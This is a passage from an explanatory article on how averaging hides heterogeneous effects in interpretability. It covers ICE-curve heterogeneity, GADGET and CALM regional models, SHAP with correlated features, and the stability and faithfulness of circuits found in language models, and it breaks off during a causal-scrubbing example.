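Nobody can inspect hundreds of such plots, so researchers also want a number for how much the curves differ. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, subtract each curve's own mean, giving a centred curve $h_i(t)$ for input $i$, and add up the squared distances from the average curve $\bar{h}(t)$. They prove that after this centring, the result depends only on the feature's interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the average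 instead of the sum and takes the square root, which puts the measure in the units of the model's output:

$$H_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(h_i(t_k) - \bar{h}(t_k)\right)^2}.$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the values of the feature at which the researcher evaluates the curves.

In the simulation, the heterogeneity $H$ is 0 for $X_1$ and $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ for both $X_2$ and $X_3$. A heterogeneity of 3.46 shows that the model uses a feature even if the feature's average curve is flat. But because $H$ is a standard deviation, it doesn't show whether the effect reverses for half the inputs or is extreme for a few.

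### Splitting the data into regions

Herbinger and colleagues use the same measure to find groups of inputs with similar effects. Their method, GADGET, tries splitting the data in two at every threshold of every candidate feature and keeps the split that leaves the least total heterogeneity within the two groups. It repeats the search inside each group until further splits bring too little improvement. The researcher then draws a separate average curve for each final group.

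In the simulation, splitting at $X_3 = 0$ gives one region where $X_2$ has a slope of −6 and another where it has a slope of +6, with no heterogeneity left in either. Herbinger and colleagues tested a similar formula, with slopes of −3 and +3, on a neural network. GADGET split the data at −0.003, almost exactly the right place, which removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity for the feature whose effect reverses. The Python package *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) produces regional plots of this kind.

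A more serious application concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected the data. Herbinger and colleagues used 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants and trained a support vector machine to predict whether COMPAS rated a person's risk of violent reoffending as high. The model had five features:

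- age;
- number of prior crimes;
- whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour;
- ethnicity;
- gender.

On average, predicted risk fell with age and rose steeply with the number of prior crimes, up to about ten. It was slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. The individual curves varied a great deal.

GADGET split the defendants at age 32 and then split each group by the number of prior crimes. Ethnicity and gender made only a small difference to the predicted risk for older defendants with few prior crimes and younger defendants with many. They made a larger difference for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias that leads to harsher predictions for some groups.

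The average plots did show a gap for both ethnicity and gender, so the researchers overstate a little when they describe this bias as hidden by the average. But the plots made the gap look small and uniform, when it was concentrated in two groups. They would have misled a defendant in one of those groups about how much ethnicity mattered in their own case. The result applies only to the researchers' own model, which imitates the scores that COMPAS produced. The commercial system may work differently inside.

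Herbinger and colleagues also report that the four regions removed 86% of the heterogeneity. This figure is itself a summary score that pools all five features, so the ones with the most heterogeneity dominate it. Suppose age starts with 60 units of squared differences, prior crimes with 38 and ethnicity with 2. If the splits reduce the first two to 8 and 4 and leave ethnicity at 2, the total falls from 100 to 14, also an 86% reduction. In the COMPAS model, the heterogeneity for ethnicity did fall, but readers need its separate figure to know by how much.

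### Building the regions into the model

GADGET explains an existing model, and its regional curves are still approximations. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposes CALM, a model that consists of such curves. CALM extends the generalised additive model, which makes a prediction by adding up the values of one curve per feature. In a CALM, a feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on other features determine which one applies.

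The method finds the conditions by first training a complex model and looking for regions where each feature's ICE curves are similar. It then fits new curves to the original data. For hourly bike rentals, the resulting model has separate curves for working days and days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An ordinary additive model would average the two curves into one that is wrong for both kinds of day.

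On 24 real datasets, CALM was more accurate than a strong additive model on 11 and about equally accurate on 13, but it needed roughly eight extra curves. A model that also includes surfaces for pairs of features was more accurate than CALM on 11 of the 24. In a study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour with CALM's curves and 34% with the pairwise surfaces. The order of the two conditions wasn't balanced across participants, so practice may explain part of the difference.

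Even these curves don't always give the full effect of a change. In the bike model, the temperature and year curves are each replaced by a different curve between 6 and 7 am. Moving the hour across that point adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour's own curve doesn't include. CALM's plots mark such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump.

### Many possible splits and small groups

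A researcher can often plot the same interaction in more than one way. In the simulation, they could split the curves for $X_2$ by the sign of $X_3$, or the curves for $X_3$ by the value of $X_2$. Splitting at $X_3 = 0$ removes all the heterogeneity for $X_2$, but splitting at $X_2 = 0$ only reduces the heterogeneity for $X_3$ from 3.46 to 1.73. CALM's training procedure discards a split that adds almost nothing to the ones it has already accepted.

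Chance can also produce splits. Herbinger and colleagues simulated four features. Only two interacted, and a third was nearly a copy of one of those two. GADGET also split on the copy, and sometimes on the fourth feature, which had no effect at all. To prevent this, they refit the model many times with the target values shuffled and measure how much heterogeneity arises without any real effects. GADGET then considers only features whose heterogeneity exceeds this level. In the simulation, this left just the two interacting features.

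The type of per-input score matters too. Shapley values divide an interaction among all the features involved, so a feature in a three-way interaction gets a third of it. In a test with interactions among three and four features, GADGET made a second round of splits in 10% of runs with Shapley values computed once at the start, 87% with Shapley values recomputed inside each region, and 90% with ICE curves.

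Different samples can also lead to different regions. The CALM paper refitted the model on five overlapping parts of each dataset and compared the results for 376 features. For 71% of the features, all five versions had exactly the same splits. That figure includes features that no version split, so agreement may be lower for features with interactions, which are the ones readers would want to know about.

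Each round of splitting can double the number of regions. The four COMPAS regions average 843 defendants each, but 32 regions would average about 105. With so few people, a regional curve may mostly reflect who happens to be in the region. CALM reduces this problem by choosing regions separately for each feature, so each curve can use a larger share of the data.

Rare effects are hard to find even with plenty of data. If an effect reverses for 1% of inputs, it adds only 4% as much to the variance as it would if it reversed for half of them. A method that chooses splits that reduce variance the most will therefore tend to split on more common differences first, and a minimum group size may prevent it from ever isolating the 1%.

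### Correlated features

Partial dependence plots and the usual kind of Shapley values combine feature values that may never occur together. If larger homes always have more rooms, changing only the number of rooms can produce a tiny home with ten rooms. The training data contains no home like this, so the model's prediction for it may be meaningless, but the average still gives that prediction full weight.

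Herbinger and colleagues measured how much this affects GADGET by increasing the correlation between the feature whose effect reverses and the feature that reverses it. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always chose the correct feature for its first split. At 0.9, with a neural network, it chose correctly in 70% of 30 runs using partial dependence, 97% using Shapley values, and 100% using accumulated local effects (ALE).

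ALE divides a feature's range into short intervals and measures how the prediction changes across each one, using only inputs whose real value lies inside it. It then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages across intervals. This avoids most impossible combinations of feature values, but opposite effects can still cancel. For $X_2$ in Molnar and colleagues' simulation, the slopes of −6 and +6 still average to zero.

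Correlation can even make every Shapley value of a feature zero when the model depends on that feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found such a case with data that lie on a ring. A smaller version needs only four equally common data points, with these predictions:

| Where | $(x_1, x_2)$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
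| In the data | (1, 0) | 1 |
| In the data | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| In the data | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0 |
| Not in the data | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | −3 |
| Not in the data | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 3 |

The first two rows differ only in $x_1$, and the prediction changes from 1 to −1, so the model uses $x_1$. At the point (1, 0), revealing $x_1$ first changes the expected output from 0 to −1, because half of the values of $x_2$ in the data lead to the prediction −3. Revealing $x_1$ second changes it from 0 to 1. These two changes average to zero, and the same is true at the other three points. A researcher who discarded features with a mean absolute value of zero would discard $x_1$.

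To remedy this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the Shapley values. The shuffled data include the corners, where the Shapley value of $x_1$ is −2 or 2, so its mean absolute value rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a small average on shuffled data does justify discarding a feature. This also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation of Shapley values, even when the approximation is inaccurate. A large average is harder to interpret, because it may come entirely from combinations of feature values that never occur in practice.

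## Averaging component scores into one circuit

Researchers who study the inside of a language model also average effects over inputs, but they score connections between the model's components instead of named features. They measure how much each connection matters on each of many prompts, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. The result is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel in these averages too. The circuit also omits the averages themselves and shows only which connections were kept.

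### From edge scores to a circuit

A transformer consists mainly of attention heads and MLP blocks. The MLP blocks process each position in the text separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so it can directly influence any of them, and each of these direct influences is called an edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a model with eight billion parameters has about a million.

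To find the circuit for the "John and Mary" task, a researcher writes several hundred prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Each prompt $x$ gets a corrupted partner $x'$, in which an unrelated name replaces the second "John". The score of edge $e$ is then

$$s_e(x) = m(x) - m(x;\, e \leftarrow x').$$

Here $m(x)$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. The second term is the same difference when edge $e$ carries its signal from the corrupted prompt.

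Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every edge and prompt, which is more than 32 million runs for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all the edges at once by multiplying the change in each edge's signal by a gradient. A slower and usually more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the original.

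Next, the researcher averages each edge's scores over all prompts and ranks the edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual rule, which is to keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

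where $m(G)$ is the logit difference of the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ the difference when every edge carries its corrupted signal, and $m(C)$ the difference when only the edges outside the circuit do. If these are 4, −1 and 3, the faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. It can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

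Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that averaging gradient-based edge scores is equivalent to scoring the model's total behaviour over all the prompts. The average is therefore a good way to find which edges contribute most to that total. It describes how the model handles each prompt only if the model uses the same mechanism for all of them.

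Suppose half the prompts have one wording and half another, and the researcher keeps the three edges whose average is furthest from zero.

| Edge | Score with wording 1 | Score with wording 2 | Average | In the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1.2 | +1.2 | 1.2 | yes |
| Q | +2 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| R | 0 | +2 | 1 | yes |
| S | +3 | −3 | 0 | no |

The model does not use this circuit on any prompt. It uses P, Q and S on prompts with the first wording, and P, R and S on prompts with the second. The circuit omits S even though S has the largest effect on every prompt.

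### How much edge scores vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge scores differ between prompts. They computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks, the "John and Mary" task and a task that requires completing a range of years with a later year. For each edge, they divided the standard deviation of the scores by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, was often close to 0.5.

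These scores contain no approximation error, so the variation comes from the prompts themselves. But the coefficient of variation doesn't show how the scores are distributed. It is 0.5 for an edge whose scores spread smoothly around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and also for an edge that has the same effect on 80% of prompts and none on the other 20%.

With EAP, the coefficient often exceeded 1. The approximate scores generally varied less than the exact ones in absolute terms, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor. An approximate score for one prompt is therefore less reliable, relative to its average, than an exact one.

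Even with a coefficient of variation of 1, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts gives a standard error of about 3% of the mean, which is small enough if only the average matters. But an error of that size can affect which edges make the cutoff for the circuit. If two edges have averages of 0.100 and 0.101, each with a standard error of 0.003, their order is close to chance, yet a cutoff between them includes one and excludes the other.

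Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to test how stable circuits are. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each set. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The average index across models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that index would share about 72 edges.

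This average also hides large differences between models and tasks. All the resamples gave the same circuit for GPT-2 small on a task about matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, but the mean overlap was only 0.33 for an instruction-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B on the years task. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in the detailed results reached 0.8, which Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

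Some of the circuits were also tiny. In a separate test of different settings, the instruction-trained Llama's circuits for the "John and Mary" task had between 3 and 12 edges. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of only 0.71.

The same test shows how much the method of combining scores can matter. On the years task, the researchers found a 16-edge circuit and a 10-edge circuit using settings that differed only in whether they combined scores with a sum or a median. These circuits shared at most three edges, because the 16-edge circuit lay entirely inside a 28-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the 10-edge one. Despite their small overlap, the 28-edge and 10-edge circuits were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

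Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. The circuits were more consistent in which edges they excluded than in which they included. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, which suggests a small stable core alongside edges that vary from circuit to circuit. The Jaccard index counts all edges equally, so it doesn't show whether a change is in the core or at the margin of the ranking.

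### How much of the instability is noise

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that better approximations or more data might remove some of this instability. Wu and colleagues tested whether a better approximation would do so, using a new scoring method called conductance-based EAP (CEAP).

CEAP corrects a flaw in EAP-IG. Both methods move from the corrupted prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. Let $a_k$ be the signal on an edge after $k$ steps and $g_k$ the gradient at that point. For an edge with a single number as its signal, the scores are

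$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

EAP-IG weights the gradients from all steps equally, while CEAP weights each gradient by how much the signal changes during its step. Suppose the signal rises by 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 0, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 2. The edge contributes 2 to the output, which is the score CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 4 by the average gradient of 1 and gives 4.

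Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their effects, while EAP-IG can rank them wrongly. They then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found a circuit for each set, using four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, so some of the instability came from the scoring method. But CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful, even though they were often more stable.

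Another result from Méloux and colleagues suggests noise. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 when they resampled the prompts and 0.799 when they paraphrased them. They left the verb task, on which circuits were relatively stable under resampling, out of the paraphrase test. The table shows the five combinations of model and task in both tests, with the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

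| Model and task | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, paraphrased | Answers that differ, resampled | Answers that differ, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.89 | 11% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.88 | 66% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.74 | 69% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.64 | 21% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.85 | 21% | 17% |

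On these five, the average overlap was 0.43 with resampling and 0.80 with paraphrasing. If differences in wording were the main cause of instability, paraphrasing should have reduced the overlap more. For the names task, though, the resampled circuits were also far less accurate, so the two tests may have differed in more than the choice of prompts. The years task is a better comparison because accuracy was similar, and the paraphrased circuits were more stable there too.

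Adding prompts or improving the scoring reduces this kind of noise but doesn't fix the problem in the table of edges P to S. With a million prompts, the averages would be extremely precise, but they would still produce a circuit that no prompt uses.

### One faithful circuit from two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues created this situation deliberately with 600 prompts, half of them additions such as "10 + 50 =" and half from a task called entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and must then name the object in one of the boxes. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the full set of prompts, keeping the top 5% of edges, and did the same for each task alone. They then tested the three circuits on new prompts.

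| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit hurts performance on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit recovers little of the performance on arithmetic. The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so a researcher who saw only its faithfulness score could easily conclude that the model handles them with one mechanism.

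The edges of the mixed circuit, however, suggest that it is mostly the two single-task circuits joined together. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. There was plenty of room for both circuits, since 5% of about a million edges is about 50,000.

The two tasks don't have to be equally common. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed the "John and Mary" task with a task of completing a repeated sequence of names. When "John and Mary" prompts made up 30% of the mixture, the circuit found on the mixture was 88% as faithful on those prompts as a circuit found on them alone. At 40%, the two circuits were equally faithful on them.

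Mixing doesn't always work this way. With EAP in place of EAP-IG, the circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had effectively dropped the second task. In another pair, each task's circuit already worked fairly well on the other task, so there was little to mix. The general pattern held for seven of the nine pairs tested with EAP and all ten tested with EAP-IG. It also held in one test on GPT-2 small that ablated each edge directly, without gradients.

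A mixed circuit is a valid list of the edges that matter for the combined prompts, but it is misleading to explain it as a single algorithm with one role for each component.

### Variants of the same task

Researchers would not normally combine tasks this different, so the practical question is whether prompts that people regard as one task also use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the sentence structure or the type of name. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on variants of the same task that differed in only one respect.

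In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The total depends heavily on entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. For repeated sequences, every circuit transferred, so changing the prompt doesn't always change the mechanism.

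Some failures were large. In one set of variants, the prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes, and only the position of the requested object changed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 at that position but 0.27 at the eighth. The edges of two circuits also overlapped less the further apart their positions were.

Other failures may have been small. Rai and colleagues counted a failure whenever a circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise they expected from the choice of test prompts. This margin was typically about 0.056, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.82 could count as a failure. They kept each circuit fixed when estimating the noise. Since Méloux and colleagues found that new prompts can produce a different circuit, the margin was probably too narrow, and some of the smaller failures may be noise.

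A one-way failure is also ambiguous, because a mechanism for adding three numbers might include everything needed to add two. In that case, only the simpler circuit would fail on the other variant. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven two-way failures as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Seven is far fewer than the 93 pairs with any failure, but four of the seven come from the "John and Mary" task, which researchers have often explained with a single circuit.

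### Circuits that depend on wording

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the same task instead of comparing averages. On the verb task, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups that matched the sentence templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group.

Using one prompt's circuit on another prompt can reverse the model's answer, even when both test whether a verb agrees with its noun. One such prompt began "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another began "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues let only the first prompt's circuit respond normally to the second prompt, the wrong form led by 22 points. Someone who used the first circuit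 to control the model on the second prompt would have pushed it toward the wrong verb form.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from small models and a limited set of templates. Endless wordings could still share a few mechanisms, as the two groups on the verb task suggest. But the paper's results show that a circuit can fail on a wording that wasn't used to find it.

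They also tested whether models trained to use few connections would merge their circuits. The training didn't clearly increase the overlap between circuits. In two coding models with similar overall performance, circuits from different templates for closing a quotation had an average overlap of 0.37 in the ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On another coding task, the overlap was 0.39 in both.

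*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found similar groups with a different method, which traces the signals that make an attention head attend to a particular word and needs only one run of the model per prompt. On the "John and Mary" task, circuits in GPT-2 small split cleanly by whether the right answer was the first or second name in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they grouped mainly by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". Because the difference between prompts that matters depends on the model, it is hard to choose the right groups in advance.

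Franco and colleagues also show how one component's score can hide two mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the same head copies the right name to the output whether that name comes first or second. When it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark. When the right name comes first, the mark can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so the details are only suggestive. A high average score for the copying head would be correct for both orders but wouldn't show that the mechanisms differ.

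These results can be consistent with the steadier circuits that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing. If each paraphrased set contains a similar mix of wordings, its average will combine a similar mix of mechanisms, and the circuit will hardly change from set to set. A circuit can therefore be stable even if some prompts don't use it.

### Shared heads, different neurons

How similar two prompts look also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds the top 10% of components for each prompt and keeps those that appear for at least half of the prompts, instead of averaging scores. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, this shared set contained a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit. With individual MLP neurons, the median was 3.9%.

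The first number is weaker evidence for one mechanism per task than it looks, because the shared heads and blocks were much the same for different tasks, with an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. So the same heads and blocks may recur across prompts mainly because almost everything the model does depends on them.

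The scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. Circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. Their method doesn't need labels for the individual prompts:

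1. Score every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total size of its scores.
3. Compress each prompt's pattern of marks into 20 numbers.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns.
5. Average the edge scores within each group and find its circuit in the usual way.

The method separated the tasks in all three mixtures tested. In GPT-2 small, it divided prompts from two tasks into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits for one task were highly faithful on that task's prompts but hardly faithful at all on the other's. When Rai and colleagues instead split the prompts at random, every group contained prompts from both tasks, and its circuit worked on both.

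Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred, the method put most prompts from the two variants into different groups. In four of these pairs, the new circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random splitting.

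The researchers also helped the method in these within-task tests by setting the number of groups to the number of variants. The automatic rule for choosing the number of groups created too many. Someone studying a new task wouldn't know the right number.

Marking edges as important or unimportant also discards the size and sign of their scores. In the earlier table, edge S would be marked the same for both wordings, although it helps with one and hurts with the other. The method could still separate those prompts because they also differ on Q and R. But if they differed only on S, the method would put them all in one group, and the average score for S would again be zero.

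## Averaging the faithfulness of a circuit

Researchers average over prompts to find a circuit, and then again to check how faithful it is to the model. The best-known result is for the "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small, whose discoverers reported a faithfulness of 87% in 2023. When they ablated the rest of the model, the logit difference in favour of the right name, averaged over many prompts, was 87% of its normal size. The circuit may do much better or worse on any one prompt.

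### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) began the criticism of this average in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, where they repeated the original test and varied its details. The original researchers replaced the activations outside the circuit with their averages over prompts containing three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They then divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a baseline.

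Several changes that sound minor moved the score:

- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it substantially.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of an average lowered it.
- Ignoring the word positions at which each component is supposed to act lowered it.
- Computing the replacement averages over more prompts raised it.

The score was also higher when the right name came second in the sentence than when it came first, which fits Franco and colleagues' finding that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two orders. The version that ablates connections at specific positions matches the circuit's definition most closely. Its median score was well over 100%, so by that test the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

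The scores differ partly because the replacement determines what the circuit has to compute. All the prompts in the replacement average call for a name, so the average preserves the information that a name comes next. Zeros would delete that information, and the circuit would have to compute it. Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation even in a tiny transformer built from a completely known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing them with zeros deletes the positions, so the circuit must include the connection only under zero ablation.

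The replacement also sets the lowest score a circuit can be expected to get. In another task, Pythia-2.8B has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model with averages, it was right about 33% of the time, the rate expected from chance. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right, because the other athlete always played a different sport. A circuit that gets a third of the answers right therefore scores no better than the fully ablated model in the first test, but well above it in the second.

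### Averaging first or dividing first

Write $g_i$ for the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ for the circuit's. There are two ways to average the faithfulness over $n$ prompts:

$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum c_i}{\sum g_i}, \qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{c_i}{g_i}.$$

The 87% is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios was substantially higher for the same circuit. Two hypothetical prompts show how far apart the results can be.

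| Prompt | Full model (logits) | Circuit (logits) | Circuit divided by model | Gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 400% | 0.3 |

The ratio of means is 3.6/4.1, or 88%, and the mean of ratios is 240%. Both are averages of 80% and 400%, but the ratio of means weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 2 gets only 2.4% of the weight. In the mean of ratios, it gets half.

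Scores for real prompts also vary widely. For the "John and Mary" circuit, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles reached 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They suggest that scores far above 100% may partly offset scores below zero in such a circuit's average, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

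### Why some scores are so extreme

Wu and colleagues reply that this variation is "largely benign" because the extreme scores come from dividing by numbers close to zero. They measure a circuit's unfaithfulness on a prompt as how far its faithfulness is from 1, so a faithfulness of 4 (400%) is an unfaithfulness of 3.

On the verb task, unfaithfulness varied widely even when each prompt had its own circuit and the circuits were all about the same size. This rules out the explanation that the variation arises because a circuit found by averaging suits some prompts better than others. Among prompts from one template in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was low for most but about 20 for one.

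The arithmetic supports their explanation. On this task, they measured the difference between two probabilities, which must lie between −1 and 1, so the circuit and the model can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 20 is possible only if the denominator, the change in the model's behaviour between the corrupted prompt and the original, is 0.1 or less.

Wu and colleagues found that extreme unfaithfulness generally occurred on prompts where the behaviour was weak, while the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to grow as the behaviour got stronger. The two hypothetical prompts follow this pattern. Prompt 2 has an extreme score of 400%, but its gap of 0.3 logits is smaller than the gap of 0.8 on prompt 1.

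A circuit of fixed size is also less complete when the behaviour is weak. As a model's behaviour gets stronger, the contributions of the most important edges grow the most, while the many minor edges contribute about the same. The minor edges therefore account for a larger share of the total on a prompt with weak behaviour, and the circuit leaves most of them out.

Scores for single prompts can also be erratic as a circuit grows. For the prompt with an unfaithfulness of 20, a circuit with only 31 edges scored 0.27, and a larger one scored about 80. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence while computing something different. To reduce this noise, they give each circuit the worst score at its size or any larger size.

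They recommend the ratio of means because it matches the usual way of finding circuits, which adds up edge scores over prompts, and because it gives less weight to prompts on which the model's behaviour is weak.

Their pattern has exceptions. Many of the correlations weren't statistically significant, partly because some templates were so easy that hardly any unfaithfulness remained to explain. In the years task, the absolute gap grew with the strength of the behaviour and then shrank. For that analysis, the researchers excluded the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range.

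### Errors that cancel

The reply explains the outliers convincingly. A score of 20,000% mainly means that the model had almost no preference, and a mean of ratios that includes such scores is not very useful. But near-zero denominators explain the 50-point spread less well, because that spread describes the middle half of the prompts. On a prompt with GPT-2 small's average logit difference of about 3.5, 50 percentage points equal 1.75 logits, enough to change the odds by a factor of almost 6.

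Wu and colleagues also tested circuits found for one prompt or one template, while the "John and Mary" circuit has to work for 15 templates. Some of the variation in its faithfulness may therefore come from the model using different mechanisms on different prompts.

A small gap can also matter. If the circuit's logit difference on prompt 2 were −0.2 instead of 0.4, the gap would still be 0.3 logits, but the circuit would rank the wrong name higher.

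Averages can also hide large errors when no denominator is close to zero. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 9 on one and −1 on the other. The ratio of means is 4/4, or 100%, and the mean of ratios is also 100%, the average of 225% and −25%. The circuit looks perfect by either measure, although it is off by 5 logits on both prompts and gives the wrong answer a higher logit on the second. The version of unfaithfulness that Wu and colleagues recommend would be 0, because it sums the signed gaps, here +5 and −5, before taking the absolute value.

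Taking absolute values first would prevent this:

$$\frac{\sum |g_i - c_i|}{\sum |g_i|}.$$

This relative error is 125% for the circuit that looked perfect and 27% for the one in the table. It still gives little weight to a small gap on a prompt where the model has almost no preference.

Another option is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which is never negative, so its values can't cancel out across prompts. However, Wu and colleagues sometimes got infinite values because rounding turned very small probabilities into exact zeros.

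Errors can cancel in an average loss, too. Causal scrubbing, a demanding test of explanations, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap won't matter. If the average loss stays the same, the explanation passes.

Suppose a model adds up lists of numbers, but its answer is always 3 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, equally often. A researcher wrongly believes that the model ignores the last number, and tests this by replacing that number's activations with those from a random list. The table shows the results.

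| Swap | How often | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| same number | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| −1 in place of 1 | 25% | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in place of −1 | 25% | 3 | 5 |

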